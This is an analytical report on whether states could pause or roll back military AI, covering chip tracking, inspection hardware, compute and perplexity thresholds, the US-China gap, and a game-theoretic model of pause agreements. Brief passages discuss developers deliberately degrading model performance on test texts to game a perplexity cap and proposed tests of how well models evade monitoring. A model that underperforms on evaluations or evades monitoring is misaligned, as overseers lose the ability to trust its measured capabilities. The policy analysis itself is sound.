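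Armed forces could prepare for a rollback by keeping an older version in regular use with some units, so that it stays tested and people remember how it behaves. They could also limit how many other systems an AI agent can access, and record which software AI has written. These measures cost money and slow adoption, so a ministry under orders to field new models within 30 days is unlikely to do much of this. A ministry that did would lose less if it had to roll back, and would depend less on its rivals doing so at the same time.

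## Can rivals verify that a halt is real?

A ministry that went back to an older model, or stopped buying newer ones, would risk much less if it knew its rivals had stopped too. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey ways to check this, assuming that each government has the money and skill to cheat well. They conclude that verification is probably feasible even at short notice, if governments want it enough to let inspectors in. But they say the great majority of the methods they cover still need years of research.

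### What an inspector would have to establish

A pause is real only if nobody in the country, military or civilian, is carrying out a large training run (the long computation that produces a new frontier model) or using existing chips for AI-run research.

A training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, which makes it much easier to detect than research by AI agents. That research runs on the same chips as everyday military software and looks the same from outside. If a pause leaves existing systems in use, each side therefore keeps the chips it would need to break the pause.

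Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests starting with companies, which would regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, to safety research and to serving customers. Outside auditors would check the figures. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI research short of switching the chips off depends on such audits. Even rules that don't mention compute need them, because the obvious way to cheat is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

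Auditors would need to know which work counts as making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work than miss work that matters, but they ignore anything that uses very little compute. The simplest definition that meets their requirements would count everything an AI company does, but they exempt some safety research and product development. They would drop some of these exemptions if auditors found them too hard to judge. A defence ministry would want its own exemptions, probably starting with cyber defence. That exemption could be hard to audit, because an agent writing and testing code to protect a network looks a lot like one doing the same for the next model.

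### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Each state would declare the chips it has, inspectors would count them, and both sides would follow new chips from the factory onwards. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors would have few factories to watch. The main gap is chips that a state bought before the agreement and left out of its declaration. Inspectors would have to look for those in sales and customs records.

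American controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, in place since 2022, show how well such records work. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. Researchers can therefore learn a lot without secret intelligence, but often only after the chips have arrived. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, and Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* puts the number of chips at up to 1.5 million.

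This is a pessimistic test, because China never agreed to the controls and had strong reasons to evade them. Under a treaty, it would have promised to declare its chips, and the United States could demand an explanation for any that were missing. But China would also have to admit to owning smuggled chips, so an honest declaration might require an amnesty.

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the nominally Singaporean company Megaspeed spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers so that Chinese firms, including Alibaba, could rent them. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely make up almost half of China's AI compute. Inspectors who counted only the chips in China would miss those that Chinese firms rent abroad.

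Finished models can also contain evidence of the hardware behind them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes a method that recovers traces of a model's starting values and searches for the type of chip that would have produced them. Six models that Chinese companies have released since April 2026 matched Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched an older type. The match doesn't prove that the models were also trained on Blackwell chips. The method requires the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so it works on models that companies publish but not on one an army keeps secret.

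A state can use satellites and energy data to monitor a rival's data centres without the rival's permission. A large data centre needs power lines and heavy cooling, because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. Katzke and Futerman expect foreign intelligence to notice a superintelligence project for this reason. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful, because developers are getting better at training one model across many separate sites, and ten small data centres look like ordinary commercial sites. Power readings can show that a building is busy, but Scher and Thiergart think a well-resourced cheat could probably disguise what its chips are doing. IFP, an American think tank, wants intelligence agencies to develop better ways to monitor a rival's compute from outside.

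### Watching what the chips do

Inspection is the least technical method. Inspectors visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leaves. States could start doing this immediately. Cameras don't show what the chips are computing, though, so inspectors would also want a log of each chip's work. They could pick entries at random, rerun the work and see whether the results match. If the log accounts for enough of the chips' time, too little is left for a forbidden training run. Rerunning the work exposes code and data, so it would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

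A device on the chip could let inspectors check the chip's location without visiting it. Servers in known places send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the server. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Someone who extracts the key can move the chip and leave a decoy to answer the messages.

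A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory to be compared with the work the owner declared, and it can control which other chips the chip connects to. One version has an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. If all this worked, inspectors would learn little beyond whether the owner had kept the rules. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one form of the guarantee in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. An air force might still refuse to fit the chips it uses to plan missions with a self-destruct mechanism that its rival had helped to approve.

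Inspectors could also slow the links between chips. Chips training a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data about how to adjust it, whereas chips that answer questions only have to send out text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each exchange takes two bytes per weight, and the outside link carries one megabyte a second. One exchange between groups would then take 23 days, while the same link could carry more than 100,000 words of text every second. Engineers can compress the exchanges and make them less often, so the limit would need a generous margin.

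Limits on the speed of links between groups of chips are attractive for military sites because inspectors need to see the cables but not the code, and the technology needs only minor changes. These limits are much less useful against AI-run research. An agent that reads papers, plans experiments and writes code produces mostly text, which a slow link can easily carry, and it can run small experiments within its own group of chips.

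### People as evidence

Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective. Unlike most devices, these methods can expose almost any kind of violation. A secret project needs researchers, electricians and people to buy the equipment. If each of 200 people had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be about 87%. With 20 people, it would be 18%.

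The 1% is invented, and the true figure may be far lower for staff with security clearances, who could go to prison for talking. Self-improving AI makes this worse because if AI agents do most of the research, fewer people know about it and inspectors have fewer people to interview.

Scher and Thiergart suggest training AI systems to refuse work that violates an international agreement. They think developers could probably do this with 2024's systems after a few years of research, but that it might be extremely difficult with much more capable ones. A government that intended to cheat could also train a model without teaching it to refuse.

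The methods also differ in what they reveal about a state that complies with the agreement. The readiness estimates here largely follow Scher and Thiergart (November 2024).

| Method | What an honest state gives away | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations and supply-chain records | How many chips it has and who sold them | Usable now, with gaps |
| Inspection and cameras | The location and layout of its data centres | Usable now, if it admits inspectors |
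| Repeating logged work | Code and data, unless the site is secure | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Location checks by chips | Roughly where each chip is | Needs chips that resist tampering better |
| Secure processors beside chips | Very little, if they work | Under two years for one version |
| Limits on links | How its chips are arranged | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
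| Satellite and energy data | Little that a rival could not already see | Usable now for large sites |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possibly unrelated secrets | Usable now |

Two years later, the demanding methods do not seem much closer to being ready. IFP recommends that the US government and industry form a consortium to build prototypes and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that none exists yet. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of a proposed agreement between the United States and China, puts the necessary technology one to two years away. A halt now would have to rely on counting chips, visiting buildings and talking to people.

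### How small a hidden cluster could be

Whether that would be enough depends on how many chips a state would have to hide. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train. Most outsiders had assumed a higher figure.

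Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves about 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one chip 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 95,000 months. A government could finish the run in three months with about 32,000 chips, in six months with 16,000 or in a year with 8,000.

At the smuggling estimates' ratio of about a kilowatt per chip, 16,000 chips need 16 megawatts. That is about 1% of the power that Nanos and colleagues attribute to the restricted chips in China.

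Better algorithms shrink this number further. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that new training methods in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Suppose this happens every year. Nesov also guesses that Anthropic's next very large model, postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. A state that wanted to overtake its rivals, rather than match their existing models, might need a training run of that size.

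| Years after the halt begins | H100 chips for a six-month run equivalent to 10²⁶ operations today | H100 chips for a six-month run equivalent to 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 | 240,000 |
| 1 | 5,300 | 79,000 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 26,000 |
| 3 | 600 | 8,800 |

A state would struggle to hide 240,000 chips, but 8,800 would fit in one medium-sized data centre. On these numbers, at first tracking chips works reasonably well against an attempt to overtake, but it works much less well after two or three years.

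The decline may be slower. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so a shrinking cluster would lose part of the benefit. Researchers also need chips to test new methods, so a halt that restricted experiments would slow further improvement. The table also leaves out the chips a secret project would need for its own experiments and failed attempts.

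AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario, Plan A, in which the United States, China and other countries delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. According to its summary, the US and Chinese governments would track 98.5% of chips, and untrackable computing would not become a realistic option for ten years. Even then, a country with two million H100s would have 30,000 untracked (1.5%), enough to finish the 10²⁶ run in a little over three months.

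Publishing research keeps a secret project from gaining much of a lead in ideas, but it also gives the project everyone else's improvements. backslashN argues that Plan A could accept this only because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use the published methods, and that Kaplan's figure casts doubt on this. Another commenter concludes that the pause could not last as long as planned. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities take, and that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan's figure is evidence that catching up secretly with most of today's models is easier than the plan assumed, but it is weaker evidence about how much compute it would take to go beyond them.

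Better algorithms also make a state's declared chips harder to check. A hundred thousand chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year, and the 10²⁶ run takes about 69 million. To rule out that run, inspectors have to account for about 92% of the chip-hours. If the compute required falls by two-thirds each year, they have to account for 97% after one year and 99% after two.

### Compute thresholds

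An agreement that banned training runs above a fixed number of operations would weaken for the same reason. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, January 2025) warned of this problem in planned rules in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China, which largely assumed that better AI would come from scaling up pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. Companies were already turning to "reasoning", in which a finished model uses more compute on each answer.

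Anthropic now says the training-compute threshold it once supported is too high. When it backed California's AI safety law SB 53, it described 10²⁶ operations as a starting point. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying only on the higher number had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for recommending a rule against its own interest, though it can't see its competitors' figures.

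A lower threshold catches more models but requires inspectors to look for smaller clusters. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 1,600 H100s for six months. Monitoring every cluster of that size would involve many more universities and ordinary companies.

Critics of Plan A say that tracking chips would create an "Orwellian dystopia". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects this objection. The objection is fairly weak while the rules cover only specialised AI chips, as American export controls do, because hardly anyone has thousands of those at home. It would become stronger if better algorithms forced inspectors to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips.

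### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a limit based on what a model has learned rather than how much compute went into it. Developers would compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives probability pᵢ to the i-th token of a text, its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is the average of −ln pᵢ over the text. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A loss of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

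Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to pass a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

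This solves one problem with compute thresholds, because a better algorithm lowers perplexity even if compute stays the same. It also reveals some changes of pace. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A developer would take 11 months to cross Pachocki's window of 0.02 at the earlier rate but seven weeks at the later one, so anyone enforcing a limit would have to check often.

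Kaplan welcomes the publication of these figures and has released Anthropic's, but objects to basing a limit on perplexity. Kaplan argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The evidence for the first objection is strong. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The scores come from tests with different settings, so small differences may not mean much. The same pattern seems to hold over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points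 out that perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity cap set at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight models, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best models (plausible range 35% to 75%). If this carries over to the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, which would not be a pause. Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over, particularly since companies under a cap would put more effort into everything the cap didn't cover.

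Even developers who aren't gaming the measure can get different results because they divide text differently. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 700 on the same page. One splits the page into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.7 per token, while the other splits it into 1,400 and scores 0.5. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that correcting for this is not difficult, and dividing the total loss by the number of characters would probably be enough.

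Deliberate cheating is a bigger problem. Developers normally want their models to do well on tests, but under a cap they would want a model to look worse at predicting text than it is. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks a developer could raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a developer could easily manipulate it by sabotaging the model's performance on a particular set of texts.

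Kaplan's third objection is that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so a company at the limit could keep making its model more capable by doing more of it. Kaplan warns that this could make the models less safe. Anthropic suggests replacing the single number with tests of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new systems AI does. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. Measuring AI's share of the work comes closest to detecting recursive self-improvement, but it requires far more access than a perplexity score, and China and the United States might well refuse to give each other that access.

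Stein-Perlman also objects to any limit on the models themselves, because developers could obey it while collecting better algorithms, then use those algorithms all at once when the pause ended or a rival stole them. Stein-Perlman therefore prefers limits on compute.

A more basic problem with using either kind of test between governments is that inspectors can test only the models a state shows them, so a state could submit an old model and keep the new one. A secure computing environment, which runs only software both sides have approved, could show that the tested model is the one in use, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a major government. Perplexity is also a measure for models that predict text, so it would be of little use in checking a drone that learned to recognise new targets.

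### Secret sites and finished models

Verification matters most at military sites, where governments are least willing to allow it. If an agreement exempted these sites, a state could put the 16,000 chips from the earlier calculation in one classified data centre and train its next model there. Inspectors could check that classified sites had only small groups of chips with slow links between them, perhaps without ever seeing what the armed force used AI for. Officers could still use existing models under these limits. A group of 128 H100s would need about 62 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, though this would fall to just over two years if algorithms improved threefold each year for three years.

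Each side would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. The inspected state would worry that a rival's camera or processor contained a hidden transmitter, while the rival would worry that the inspected state had tampered with it. They could build the devices together or let each side choose some at random to take apart, but either approach would take time to arrange. An inspection visit might also show an enemy what to attack.

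Withdrawal is much harder to verify than a pause because software is easy to copy. Inspectors can watch a state delete an AI model, just as they can watch it cut up a missile, but they can't know that it has no other copies of the model. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights fits on a portable drive. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights from leaving a monitored data centre. This could work for future models, but it comes too late for models that armies already run on their own networks and for those whose weights anyone can download.

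Inspectors could still look for signs that an armed force was using a model it had promised to withdraw. Running the model for a whole army would take many chips, and thousands of soldiers would know about it. A small planning staff or cyber unit could run the same model on a few servers, and hardly anyone else would notice. An agreement could therefore make a withdrawn model much less useful to a large force, even if inspectors couldn't prove that the model was gone.

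Weapons that rewrite their own software also make verification harder. Inspectors can normally confirm that a program is the approved version by computing a short digital fingerprint from its code. Any change to the code changes the fingerprint, so inspectors could not tell from it whether a weapon had fixed a small fault or become much more capable. An agreement would probably have to ban self-editing entirely, and inspectors would need access to the weapons in service to check compliance.

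## How much time does a halted state have?

A state that has stopped can accept slow or imperfect inspections if its rival would need a long time to catch up. For the United States, that time depends first on how far behind China is now. Published estimates of the gap in AI models range from about two months to a year, while the gap in compute is far larger.

### The gap in models

Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI range from two to twelve months. A witness from the America First Policy Institute told Congress that China was about seven months behind, according to AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up*. The Cipher Brief gives a similar figure from the research group Epoch AI, and estimates of three to six months for openly released Chinese models. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, cites a range of six to twelve months. Asia Society's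 *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap has narrowed from 12 to 14 months to two or three.

The United States and China look closest in public rankings. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that in March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 39-point lead means that voters prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. But casual votes barely test whether a model can find flaws in software or do AI research, abilities that matter more to a state deciding whether to halt. Rankings also leave out models that companies in both countries have not released.

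### The gap in compute

One of China's largest AI data centres, built by Huawei at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate this in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They counted cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put Horinger's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Even at the top of that interval, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

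The largest sites are a poor measure of national totals, but chip production supports the same conclusion. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. The gap probably won't close soon. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in the high-speed memory that AI chips need to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period.

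China also uses chips it didn't make, some smuggled and others rented abroad. Chinese companies rent foreign computing power equivalent to a million H100s in 2026, and this could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. Rented chips would be less useful in a breakout, however, because the United States could press host countries to cut China off.

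China is short mainly of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, less than two and a half times as much. If China suddenly got many more chips, it would have data centres to put them in.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) partly explains how China can be only months behind with so little compute. Export controls constrain a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run, so a Chinese company can gather enough chips to train one strong model even if the country has far fewer left for experiments and for serving customers. Chinese developers also keep up by learning from American models.

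### The missile gap and its limits

In the late 1950s, many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few such missiles and that the United States was ahead. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect China to win if America slows down are making a similar mistake about China's capabilities. *Do we have an AI gap* adds that the missile gap was a useful rallying cry for people who wanted more spending, and that talk of an AI gap has the same use.

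The compute figures support Vagle. A country that makes a twenty-fifth as much compute as its rival is unlikely to overtake it if the rival pauses for a few months. But a Chinese developer can improve its model through distillation, which means training it on an American model's answers. The Soviet Union had no similar way to improve its missiles. In a report summarised by CNAS (2026), Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum argue that Chinese developers distil American models without permission to get around their shortage of chips, and that this produces gains "at an otherwise impossible speed and scale".

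A participant in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* points out that distillation doesn't take the copier right up to the frontier. The same speaker warns that a constant gap of six to nine months may not be reassuring, because a nine-month-old model could still be dangerous once AI passes certain levels of capability. Anthropic wants Washington to "avoid squandering our advantage" by making it harder for China to catch up. The company has a commercial interest in stopping others from copying its models, but it may still be right about how much copying helps.

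Vagle's analogy is therefore better at showing that China is unlikely to leap ahead than how long the United States could safely pause. Photographs of missile sites settled the argument in 1961, but photographs of Horinger can't show what China's researchers have learned or copied, although they can show roughly how many chips China has there.

### Why a follower slows down near the frontier

Copying helps a follower less once the leader has stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this effect with two countries. The follower improves its AI through its own research and through diffusion, or knowledge it picks up from the leader. Distillation, published papers and stolen code would all count. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, so the follower gains less from it as the gap narrows.

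In the simplest version, each month the follower's own research adds a constant amount a and diffusion closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap. A leader that stops with a lead of G₀ stays ahead for ln(1 + δG₀/a)/δ months.

Suppose the follower is 100 points, or six months, behind the leader and has kept pace by gaining about 17 points a month, about 13 from diffusion and the rest from its own research. When the leader stops, the follower closes 69 points of the gap in the first six months. By then diffusion adds only about 4 points a month, so the last 31 points take another six months, and the follower needs 12 months in total to close a six-month gap.

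Gan's main version also lets research speed up as compute grows and AI does more of the work, and in it diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan did not measure this share, but took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. The result is sensitive to the lag. In the simpler version, diffusion's share is 80% with a six-month lag, but it would be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

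On these assumptions, the United States could stop alone for up to 12 months and still be just ahead when it restarted. In Gan's scenario, two countries that race at full speed face an 80% risk of catastrophe. If the leader alone stops for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the risk falls to 29%. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly more, to 27%. The main benefit of an agreement is that the pause can last longer, and a 24-month pause would cut the risk to 7%.

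These percentages depend heavily on when the danger ends. Gan assumes that it ends for everyone once the first country builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, perhaps because that country then defends the world against the other's AI. If the second country's programme stays dangerous until it also builds such AI, the risk is 94% with the 12-month solo pause and 79% with the 24-month joint one. The lower figures therefore make the case for halting alone look stronger than the evidence justifies.

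A leader that slows down without stopping can also lose its lead. At full speed, the leader in Gan's model spends half its compute on making AI more capable. It stays ahead indefinitely if it keeps spending at least 0.86% of its compute this way, but at 0.5% the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The timing of a slowdown also matters. A rule that slows the leader whenever the monthly risk gets too high would raise the global risk from 80% to 97%. Most of the delay would come near the end, so the follower would catch up when AI was most capable and most dangerous.

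### Why an agreement weakens as compute grows

During an agreed pause, both countries stop training better models but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that a country needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. After two years, each country would have 16 times as much compute and could do its own research four times as fast. If the follower then broke the pause, it would catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12, even though the gap between their models would not have changed during the pause.

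The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. An inspection standard that works on the first day of a pause can therefore fail later. Suppose the parties agree to detect any cheating within a year. If the follower breaks out 12 months into the pause, it catches up after another 8.61 months. Inspectors who discover the breakout in the tenth month after it began have met the standard, but the follower is already ahead.

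The agreement also has to be worth keeping for both countries. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause, 3.2 from breaking out if its rival doesn't respond in time, 1 from a race and 0.6 from waiting while its rival advances. If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts and both get 1. Breaking out stops being worthwhile when inspectors have about a 32% chance of catching it in time, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5.

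Monitoring must therefore give inspectors that 32% chance, and each country will pay at most 1.5 for it, which is what the country gains from an agreement instead of a race. If the response window is shorter, inspectors must work faster to keep the same chance. With Gan's numbers, monitoring costs each country about 10.3 divided by the window's length in months. The table assumes the leader can restart immediately.

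| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of monitoring to each country | What remains of the gain of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months of the pause, when the window is 6.89 months long. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but neither country would gain enough from the agreement to pay them.

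A 32% chance of detection is enough only if governments trust their rivals to do the same calculation. A follower that broke out anyway would succeed 68% of the time, which a defence ministry would probably find unacceptable. In this example, even a 50% chance of catching a breakout would cost 1.56 on the first day, already more than the agreement is worth.

### Which assumptions set the date

The figure of 18.9 months is an illustration rather than a forecast. The values that the example assigns to a country's survival and strategic control determine the payoffs, and Gan says that "no evidence guides" those values. The monitoring cost is also invented. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the date depends on each.

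| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race, not 50% | 2.9 |
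| Full-speed development takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

In the example of a three-year pause, the agreement lasts for nearly the whole period if monitoring is cheaper. After month 31.8, a secret project could not catch up before the leader is due to restart, so a breakout no longer works as Gan describes.

Under matched safety research, the follower promises to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. This research makes a joint pause safer and therefore more valuable, so each country has less to gain by cheating and more reason to pay for monitoring. The agreement holds longer even though the follower could catch up just as quickly as before.

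Each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement's life by about four months. Gan considers a country that resumes research, but a state that had also withdrawn AI from its armed forces would have to put it back. The Pentagon needed seven months to replace Claude. If the leader needed that long to respond, the condition for an agreement would fail on the first day, because 7 plus 6.89 is more than 12.

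When Gan varied the diffusion rate, compute growth, monitoring cost and a few other inputs one at a time, compute growth and monitoring cost changed the date most. The assumption that compute doubles every six months is plausible for the United States, since Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That rate looks too fast for China's own chips, at least at Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents between August 2026 and February 2028, which means doubling in nearly two years. If that site is typical, a Chinese breakout on domestic chips would become easier more slowly than in the example.

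The 18.9-month figure depends on a race being dangerous enough to make a pause worthwhile, but not so dangerous that nobody would dare to restart. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% with a joint pause and 40% with a race. Under the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, which supplies many of the other inputs, a race that began at the start of the pause would have an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused and let the follower overtake it than join in. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to restart doesn't deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race has become safe enough for the threat to be believable, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, both countries gain so little from stopping that the agreement lasts barely more than a day.

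### When rivals are nearly equal

China may be a stronger rival than Gan's follower. At the same level of capability, that follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute. Mahmood puts China's production of AI compute at about 4% of America's. If smuggled and rented chips roughly double that, China has the equivalent of about 8%, though this comparison is crude because annual production isn't the same as the total stock of chips. In Gan's calculation, a follower whose own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed, which corresponds to about 7% of the compute, catches up in 9.1 months, and the agreement holds only until month 8.

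A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so an agreement can't start unless monitoring gets cheaper; halving its cost is enough.

If the two countries have equally capable AI, whichever breaks out immediately takes the lead. How long the agreement lasts depends on how big a lead would be decisive. If a lead equal to the first six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible at Gan's baseline cost. The agreement holds until month 12.4 if a decisive lead requires 12 months' worth of progress, and until month 22.8 if it requires all 18 months of development.

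In the main example, Gan treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat in itself. But if the leader waited out the entire three-year pause while the follower cheated, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. It would have far more compute and would soon regain the lead. Being overtaken temporarily matters only if the rival can use its advantage before the leader catches up, which is most plausible in cyber operations. For most other military purposes, The Cipher Brief's article suggests that a halted state has longer, because armed forces take years to turn a new technology into a battlefield advantage. The Pentagon's four-day adoption of Gemini shows that a model can be installed quickly, but not that it improves combat performance as quickly.

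Mahmood reports that US policymakers believe the country needs a lead of up to two years before it negotiates, but doubts that rivals of unequal strength often sign such deals. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also recommends extending the lead, to allow more time for managing risks and to gain leverage. In Gan's model, a wider gap gives the leader longer to respond. But a leader that is further ahead would probably also win more in a race, which leaves the follower with less to gain from an agreement. If the leader expects 60% of the control instead of 50%, the agreement holds for less than three months. Gan calculates these effects separately, so it is unclear which would be stronger.

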